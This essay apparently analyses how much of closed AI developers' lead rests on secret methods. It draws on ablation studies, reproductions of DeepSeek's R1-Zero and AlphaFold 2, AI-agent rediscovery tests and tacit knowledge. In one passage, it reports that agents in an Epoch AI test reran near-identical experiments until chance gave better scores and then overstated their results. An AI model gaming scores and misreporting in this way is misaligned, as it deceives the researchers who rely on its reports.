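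The threefold estimate comes from models in the research literature, so secret techniques don't explain the shortfall. Most of it must come from the limits of the experiment or from errors in the estimate. A shortfall of similar size in a study of closed models would therefore be weak evidence of secret techniques.

Others had already suspected that data was the larger factor, and Epoch AI suggests that "algorithmic progress" may therefore be a misnomer. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) adds that some of the improvement comes from training models to do well on benchmarks. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages.

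### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier study's estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

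Most components made little difference to efficiency. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) improved it by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and replacing an older optimizer by 1.67. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, improved it by a factor of 1.87. Different learning-rate schedules changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

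All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Including estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisation brings the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Multiplying the separate gains also overstated the combined gain, predicting a 21.7-fold improvement instead of 7.9-fold. For the changes made since the original Transformer, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold, but the team measured 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and using individual training runs instead gives 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

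To look for the missing factor of 290, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. In both cases the avoidable part of the prediction error, E, fell as a power of compute:

E = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The small post-2017 changes barely altered the exponent, so their benefit stays roughly the same at every scale.

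Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352. The "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected an earlier habit of building models too large for the amount of training text, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. The two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in logarithms.

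That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained out of the original 22,000, but the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the fitted error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the explained total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The unexplained factor could then be as high as 45, or nothing could be left to explain. The 22,000-fold estimate may also be about ten times too high, which would by itself eliminate the remainder.

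The study stops in 2023. One critic objected that it ablates only six changes, while DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 use dozens of later ones, including an optimizer that gives about a twofold gain. The team replied that it aimed to explain the earlier period. Both points are fair, but they mean the study can't provide a total gain from public methods to compare with a 2026 closed model.

### Techniques that look bad in small models

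*Compute-dependent* techniques are those that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested for this difference on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. A value above 1 in the table means that the technique reduced the compute needed to match the unmodified model.

| Technique | Expected to depend on scale? | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
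|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | No | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reduce the computation or memory needed to relate words to one another. Both harmed the smaller model but were about neutral in the larger one. A team with only enough compute for the smaller test might have abandoned both.

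The combined benefit of the three supposedly scale-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so a gain measured in a small model can also be too high for a larger one. These techniques interacted very little, since multiplying their separate gains gives 3.65 in the smaller model, close to the measured combined gain of 3.48.

The experiment is too small to settle much. Every run stopped after 50,000 steps, long before the models had finished improving. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both ended with a lower error than the unmodified model, so by the paper's definition their values should be at least 1, but the paper reports values below 1. Correcting them upwards would strengthen the case that these techniques improve with scale.

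For the techniques with the largest effects, the team relied on published results. It estimates that the Transformer saved a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts designs a factor of 7 to 11. Gundlach and colleagues estimate no more than 2 for mixture-of-experts. An analyst estimating the total from public research could therefore change it several-fold by choosing a different paper for one technique.

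In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) also concludes that richer companies have a research advantage. Josephson, who worked on the experiment, acknowledges that it held the data fixed and left out post-training.

### Four small choices and long texts

Components can also interact in ways that standard tests don't detect. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues studied why some models handle long documents better than others by training OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They used the same data for every model, with 140 billion tokens of ordinary training followed by 10 billion tokens of longer text.

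The team varied four design choices, each of which the Llama, Qwen or Olmo developers had made in at least one model:

- how the network normalises its internal values;
- whether parts of the attention mechanism share stored information to save memory;
- whether some layers see only a "sliding window" of nearby text;
- how long the passages are in the main training stage.

Most of these choices do little harm alone. Adding a sliding window lowered the score on a long-document test by 1.1 points in a model without shared attention, but by an average of 9 points in models that already had it. The lowest score in the set, 29.9, was 47 per cent below the highest, 56.4, and the best predictor of a model's score was how many of the four choices it combined.

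Developers would have had little warning from training error, which explained only 29 per cent of the variation in later long-document scores, or from a set of 16 standard benchmarks, which explained 17 per cent. Yet extending the models early in training already revealed the difference, and it persisted after 2 trillion tokens in the two designs that were followed further.

Undisclosed knowledge could plausibly include which combinations of components to avoid. Every component in the worst model is public and has a good reason behind it, but a team that assembled them from different papers would not have known that the combination was bad. A closed developer that has run such tests would know, and an estimate that adds up the value of individual components would miss that knowledge.

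The tests take a lot of compute, though. OlmPool used about 170,000 chip-hours on H100s. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole final training process for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. OlmPool therefore used about an eighth as much compute to study four design choices in a smaller model.

### What each stage of training adds

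The Olmo 3 release also covers the later training stages that most ablation studies leave out. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens of specialised data, less than 2 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's training text up to that point, raised its average mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose only from 62.3 to 66.9.

Post-training had three stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The team made two models this way, "Think", which reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct", which answers directly. The table gives their scores after each stage on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench), following precise instructions (IFBench) and MMLU.

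| Test | Think: fine-tuning | Think: + DPO | Think: + RL | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: + DPO | Instruct: + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning added 12 points to Instruct and 2 to Think on AIME, but 3 to Instruct and 13 to Think on IFBench, although both models come from the same base. Because the gain varies this much by model and benchmark, an analyst cannot transfer a single value for it to a closed model.

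The team also tested DPO and reinforcement learning separately on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average on ten tests was 70.1 after fine-tuning, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added, and 74.1 with both. DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. This 0.4-point difference is too small to mean much, since the scores come from single runs and some of the tests vary by about a point between runs.

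The team found a larger interaction between data and training method. Fine-tuning an early version of the model to imitate answers written by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. But when the team paired the same kind of answers with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model and used DPO, the average rose to 72.9. A closed developer and an open one could therefore get opposite results from identical data if they used different training methods.

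Part of the first stage's gain comes from distillation, so it depends on knowledge that the Olmo recipe doesn't contain. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Think model was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

How much a training stage contributes also depends on how long it runs. Ettinger and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on their 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, using the same data. Its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, not because the model had stopped improving. A developer with more compute could have trained for longer with the same public method. An analyst who treated the 750-step result as the limit of public knowledge would have mistaken the effect of limited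 compute for the effect of undisclosed methods.

Other open developers arrange the stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the saved versions of Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and of an Olmo 3 variant that skipped fine-tuning and DPO. These releases allow comparisons between recipes, but so far each team has mostly tested variations of its own recipe. The Olmo team says that reinforcement learning experiments were too slow and expensive for it to test every dataset and algorithm, so it tested new algorithms mainly on mathematics and reused the smaller model's data mix for the larger one.

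### From open recipes to closed models

These results apply to a closed model only if they hold at a much larger scale. The grid experiment's biggest runs used less than a millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, and the evidence on Transformers and sparse attention suggests that some techniques help far more in large runs than in small ones. If so, small ablations underestimate the benefit of public methods, which makes secrets look more important than they are. Other gains shrink in larger models, so the error could go in either direction.

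Interactions between recipe changes add further error. Multiplying the separate gains overstated the combined gain about threefold in both the grid experiment and the study by Gundlach and colleagues. OpenAI's estimated advantage over DeepSeek at equal compute was between 1.9-fold and 4.6-fold, so the method's typical error is about as large as the gap it is meant to measure.

Closed developers may also use different components, which ablations of public recipes can't identify. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly discover compute multipliers, most of them around 1.2, some around 2, and once in a while around 10. Ten secret techniques with multipliers of 1.2 each would combine to about 6 if they didn't interact, but each one alone would be hard to distinguish from slightly better settings.

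Post-training is the hardest part to include. Researchers usually report pre-training ablations as compute multiples and post-training ablations as points on a benchmark, and no one has combined the two into a single total for a reasoning model. The ablations also miss engineering that saves time without changing the arithmetic. Better software made Olmo's reinforcement learning more than three times as fast, which let the team run longer experiments, but comparing scores at equal compute doesn't capture that speedup.

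It is hard to tell what causes the part of a performance gap that ablations leave unexplained. For example, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, as the open models Pythia and Cerebras-GPT did in 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously accounts for the difference. The company may have had better settings or unpublished methods. It also trained on 4 million books, about 2.1 terabytes of text, while the open models' dataset had about 0.1 terabytes of books. Access to data could therefore account for most of the tenfold advantage. Ablations of the open recipes would not have shown this, because they could not remove books that the open dataset never contained.

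## Reproduction attempts as tests of published recipes

A reproduction attempt tests whether a team can get the same result as the original developers using only what an outsider would have. Ablation studies, by contrast, remove parts from a recipe that already works. Reproduction is the most direct way to measure what a team can achieve with public knowledge, although most attempts cover only one stage of training or a very small model.

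| Attempt | What the team starts with | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Released code, data and settings | The release includes everything needed to run it |
| Rebuild | A written description | The description is enough for a skilled team |
| Rediscovery | The result, and perhaps a few hints | Outsiders can find a method without being told it |

### Rerunning released code

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, and all contestants use the same public dataset. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

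Reruns differ slightly even with the full code. One contestant reran the code behind a record of 86.10 seconds and got 86.74. Their improved version took 86.22 seconds, which beat the rerun but not the official record. The maintainer therefore subtracted the 0.52-second improvement from the old record and set the new one at 85.58.

A related contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Its organisers accepted a baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, but in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass a stricter statistical check. The hardware also adds some variation, because graphics processors can give slightly different results even with the same code and random seed.

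Discrepancies of about 1 per cent hardly matter for estimating the knowledge gap. The obstacle to reproducing large models is the compute required. Repeating the final training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would take another 1.4 million chip-hours and produce a model that anyone can already download.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek's reinforcement learning

The best-documented reproduction attempts are of R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked demonstrations. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) summarises what DeepSeek disclosed about it: the GRPO algorithm, rewards for correct answers and for separating the reasoning from the answer, and a prompt template.

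DeepSeek also applied the procedure to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems. That score gave outsiders a fair target because they could download the same starting model.

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to match DeepSeek's result on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's first run with plain GRPO scored only 30 per cent, or about nine problems on average, compared with about 14 for DeepSeek's model.

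GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The team sampled 16 answers per question and gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. If four answers are correct, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

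Yu and colleagues found several problems with this procedure and fixed them one after another.

| Version | AIME 2024 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | +8 |

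Two of the fixes concern answer length. The program had penalized answers that exceeded the limit, even when the reasoning was sound. The team first excluded those answers from training, then added a penalty that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can change in one round of training. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted. The model soon gave nearly identical answers to the same question. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept its answers more varied.

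The equal-weight fix makes every token count the same, regardless of the answer's length. Plain GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a hundredth as much as one in a 100-token answer. That made it hard to teach good long reasoning or discourage long stretches of gibberish.

The last fix excludes questions from which the model learns nothing. If all 16 answers to a question are correct, every advantage is zero, and such questions become more common as the model improves. The team kept sampling until each batch contained only questions with both right and wrong answers.

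This fix shows the largest gain in the table, but the team added it last, and the gains might differ in another order. The final three-point lead over DeepSeek equals only about one competition problem.

The team needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek, but each step can involve extra sampling, so it didn't necessarily use half the compute. It also had to build its own set of 17,000 questions. To make the answers easy to check, it had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, a question with the answer 11 − 2√6 became one that asks for the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

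### What was missing from DeepSeek's account

Yu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's paper may have left out critical training details, and they cite seven other papers whose teams also had trouble reproducing its results. But the fixes Yu and colleagues found may not be what DeepSeek left out. DeepSeek may have used different settings, better questions or something else.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) is evidence that the fixes weren't essential. It started from the same Qwen model but used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group. It kept the algorithm and rewards simple, and still beat DeepSeek's result on AIME 2024 and two other tests with a tenth as many training steps.

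One team closed the first run's 17-point shortfall with a list of fixes, and another closed it with a plain version of an older method. The shortfall therefore does not show that DeepSeek withheld knowledge worth 17 points. Both teams published in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek published R1, so whatever DeepSeek left out of this part of its account gave it only a short advantage.

Neither attempt reproduced R1, which went through further stages of training on a much larger base model. DeepSeek got far better scores from Qwen2.5-32B by training it on R1's answers than by using reinforcement learning. But rebuilding the reinforcement learning is a better test of whether outsiders understood the method.

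### Working from hints about AlphaFold 2

The academics who built RoseTTAFold had much less information. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure in a single system, starting from a comparison of related protein sequences. They also knew that it used attention and a component that handles rotations of the structure consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the training objectives or the other training innovations. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

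The team that tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 had to rediscover part of the method, though hints had ruled out many possible designs. It came within ten points of AlphaFold 2 in seven months. The remaining gap doesn't cleanly measure what DeepMind had kept secret, because the two teams also used different amounts of compute.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. This assumes 64 Nvidia V100 chips running for four weeks at 30 per cent of their peak speed. The implied peak is about 30 trillion operations per second per chip, which is roughly right for a V100 without its specialised matrix units. Those units raise the peak about fourfold. If the team had used them and still reached 30 per cent of peak, RoseTTAFold would have taken about twice as much compute as AlphaFold 2, and more of the difference in score would have to come from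 missing knowledge.

### AI agents as outsiders

Reproduction attempts by people are hard to compare because teams differ in skill and budget, and nobody knows what their members have heard from colleagues. AI agents make the conditions easier to control. A researcher can cut off an agent's internet access, fix its budget, repeat the test, and use a method published after the agent's training data ends.

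*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique that the agents had never seen.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often gets only one score for a whole attempt. With SDPO, it also gets feedback such as an error message. SDPO shows this feedback to the same model and recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempt. Tokens that become much less likely probably contributed to the mistake, so training can correct those choices without generating a new answer.

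Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for the extra training time it needed. The method seems to have come from earlier ones that the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until random variation produced a better score, and overstated their results in their write-ups.

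The researchers then tested agents that knew the method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 received its text in a separate experiment. None matched the original score. Astra did best with a partial version of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

The second test, in which the agent has the paper, separates the effect of the missing idea from the difficulty of carrying it out. Suppose an agent achieves 15 per cent of the gain without the paper and 60 per cent with it. The paper then adds 45 percentage points for that agent, and poor execution accounts for the other 40. Without the second test, all 85 missing points would be attributed to the missing idea. Both tests should use the same agent, because Astra is a stronger model than Sol as well as a better-informed one.

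Prime Intellect got very different results from the step-counting contest. It ran 18 models offline, 153 times in all, and told them that a better recipe existed but not what it was. The models started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the difference between the baseline and the record, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 per cent.

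A larger compute budget can't explain why Fable 5 did so much better here. Its best run used about 1,700 GPU-hours (8.7 days on eight H200 chips), little more than half of Epoch AI's allowance. But the tasks were different. The contest rewards many small improvements to settings and optimizers, each of which an agent can test quickly, while SDPO required a less obvious idea. Prime Intellect says that none of the agents in the contest found a fundamentally new method and that all the winning ingredients resembled published ones.

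Some agents may also have recalled published record-setting solutions. When researchers ran agents on an early version of the main NanoGPT contest, Claude Opus 4.7 named a later record and applied its technique. Agents can fairly use general knowledge of published methods in a test of public knowledge, but recalling the specific solution makes a method look easier to rediscover than it is.

The Prime Intellect result suggests that outsiders could recover much of a closed developer's advantage through systematic experiments, if that advantage consists mostly of small refinements. But the contest uses a tiny model, and similar experiments at frontier scale would be far slower and more expensive.

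Another type of test gives agents the central question of a research paper that isn't yet public. Agents did all the engineering for two such projects, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among the things the agents lacked.

### Putting a price on a secret

Rediscovery tests could measure undisclosed knowledge by how much an outsider would have to spend to find an equally good method. A July 2026 experiment estimated such costs for the NanoGPT speedrun. The researchers interviewed two leading contestants and used an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. They concluded that people need about 16 hours to make training 1 per cent faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

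They used this rate to calculate an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The agents could spend up to $10,000 on chips and model use. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, while two older models made no improvement that survived retesting.

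These figures depend strongly on the cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement takes $1,000 of human work, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it takes $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400.

The more useful comparison for estimating the knowledge gap is between inventing a technique and copying one. By the AI model's estimate, each 1 per cent gain took about two hours of work with borrowed ideas and about 16 hours with original ones. At those rates, if a secret makes training 10 per cent faster, an outsider would need about 160 hours to find an equivalent but only 20 hours to copy it. Disclosing the secret would save the outsider about 140 hours, or $21,000 at $150 an hour.

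The contestants' own figures don't support such a large difference. Three of the six records they discussed drew on published work and took 61 hours for a combined 3.6 per cent gain, or 17 hours per percentage point. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2 per cent, or 13 hours per point. Borrowing ideas didn't reduce the hours per point, because the contestants still spent most of their time reading, tuning and testing. Six records are too few to settle the question, but the AI model's estimates are weak too. Its estimate for one record was about seven hours of work, when the contestant reported 40.

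If getting a technique to work takes as much effort as inventing it, learning a closed developer's ideas would save rivals less effort than one might expect.

These prices also leave out most of what a frontier developer would pay for. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. At a frontier company, experiments use most of the computing budget.

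The last part of a gap can take much longer to close than the first. In the step-counting contest, Fable 5 closed 41 per cent of the gap to the human record on its first day, but needed nearly eight more days to close another 41 per cent. An estimate based on the first day's rate would have badly underestimated the total time.

Estimates of the effort needed to rediscover a secret also go out of date as tools improve. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that the score on a benchmark of agents' ability to post-train other models rose from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 per cent for Opus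 4.6 in about six months. Rediscovering the same secret could therefore take half as many hours after one or two generations of models.

### What failures and successes can prove

A reproduction attempt can fail even when the recipe is complete. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow during reinforcement learning and lead to very different results. Weak execution can also make a good idea look useless. In Prime Intellect's test, Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalisation technique because of its own scaling errors, and weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run. The best agents retested borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the recipe. Some of this skill is hard to write down, so a team may lack it even with complete instructions.

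A successful attempt may depend on knowledge that the team didn't have to supply. Both successful rebuilds of R1-Zero's method started from Qwen2.5-32B, whose training data Alibaba has not released. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that Qwen2.5 models already follow instructions well and reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning. They tried the method on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral, and saw different patterns of learning. Success with Qwen might therefore not carry over to a base model built entirely from public data.

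Yu and colleagues saw almost no checking or reflection early in training and much more later. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zeng and colleagues' findings, because reinforcement learning can make a rare behaviour common. But in that case the behaviour came from Alibaba's undisclosed pre-training, and the public method only made it more frequent.

The published record is also selective. Suppose a paper omits a vital step, and each of 20 teams independently trying to reproduce the method has a 10 per cent chance of guessing it. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one team succeeds, and if only successful teams publish, the recipe will look complete. Yu and colleagues did report their failed first run, but in a paper about how they fixed it. Companies have little reason to publish successes or failures, so some of the fastest reproductions may never become public.

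Tests with agents can reduce this problem because researchers can report every run. Prime Intellect released the records of its runs, including unsuccessful ones. Its main results are still selective, since it usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising. The 82 per cent for Fable 5 is therefore the best of several attempts, and a typical run would probably have closed less of the gap.

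## Tacit knowledge that written recipes leave out

A team can have a complete recipe and still fail to reproduce the original result, because following a recipe takes skill that isn't in it. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit knowledge and summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted by Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*). For example, most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they do it.

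The average training paper leaves out three sorts of knowledge:

- **Secrets** are facts that the developer has on record but keeps back, such as the proportions of its data mix.
- **Unrecorded details** would be easy to write down, but nobody did, because they seemed trivial or because nobody knew that they mattered.
- **Judgement** is the ability to tell, for instance, whether a jump in training error will pass by itself. People learn it mainly by practice.

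Full disclosure would reveal a developer's secrets but not its tacit knowledge, which includes both what people have not put into words and what they perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this sense of the term from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, a closed developer could publish everything it has in writing and keep much of its lead.

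### Seven laboratories and a laser

The classic study of this problem, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how seven British laboratories learned to build a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

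Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with access to internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. Two attempts to learn from people who knew all the details but had never built the laser failed.

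Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. Other details had simply never been written down. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Visitors to another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

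Written instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

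Collins concedes that the laser was an unusually good case for the argument, because the field was new and the work was experimental. The study also doesn't prove that nobody could have succeeded alone. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. Unlike a laser, a training recipe consists largely of software, which a second team can copy exactly.

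### Copying the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if it had all the documents.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives several reasons to believe that written designs leave out necessary knowledge. Robert Oppenheimer expected about six physicists to solve the theoretical problems of the first atomic bomb, but the technical staff at Los Alamos grew to about 3,000, largely because of practical engineering problems. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the design, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even though it had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.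 American designers said a new colleague needed five years to become useful. One had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, which took much of the time, and they had different resources. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to the Los Alamos documents and still failed in its first two tests, but it was deliberately trying a new type of design. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. Many of the designers also opposed a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress skills that only testing could maintain. MacKenzie discusses most of these objections and still considers tacit knowledge important.

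An American experiment offers limited evidence that written sources can replace tacit knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, a weapons laboratory had physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience design a bomb from unclassified sources. A weapons designer told them it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) recounts that official reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the yield unwarranted. Nobody built the device, so the experiment didn't test whether the same people could have cast the explosives or machined the plutonium.

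Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, costlier and more likely to fail early on, but probably doesn't stop it. If the same is true of AI, a lack of tacit knowledge should appear in the estimates as extra months and wasted compute, not as a capability outsiders never reach.

### What training logbooks record

Published logbooks give some idea of how much work a training paper omits. In 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model trained on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company published the full day-to-day logbook so that other researchers could build on the work.

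The OPT-175B team expected training to take about 33 days without interruption, but it took about two months. *OPT Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* reports at least 35 manual restarts and more than 70 automatic ones. The reference page *OPT-175B* estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

Besides hardware failures, the team sometimes saw the training error diverge, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. They noticed that this tended to happen when the loss scale, a number that keeps very small values from being rounded to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, fell to zero. A paper can describe that warning sign in a sentence, but it is harder to explain how long to wait before intervening or which saved state to return to.

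*ML Engineering* (2024) lists similar logbooks for other models, including BLOOM and GLM-130B, and recommends them as some of the best sources on unstable training. The K2 Team's 58 training logs are a more recent example. Automatic logs show what happened in a run, but someone has to write down the reasons for each decision.

### A bug that cost a trillion tokens

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an attempt to supply those reasons. It describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a fully open model with 3 billion parameters, and criticizes published reports for showing only what worked.

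After training on 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was doing worse than it should have been. Nothing had crashed, and the model was still learning. *What training a world-class LLM looks like* explains that the team caught the problem only because it was carefully comparing the model's progress with an earlier model's.

The cause was in the tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's parameters among several chips. Each chip fills its share with random starting values generated from a number called a seed. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that all the chips had the same seed, so their values were copies of one another when they should have been independent. The team fixed this with one line of code that added each chip's own number to the seed, but they had to restart the run from the beginning.

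The final recipe would specify tensor parallelism and perhaps how to choose the starting values. It would leave out what score to expect after 1 trillion tokens, how large a shortfall has to be before it is more than noise, and why an engineer should suspect the seeds when the data, the learning rate or the architecture could also be at fault. Someone then had to judge that fixing the fault was worth throwing away 9 per cent of the planned training.

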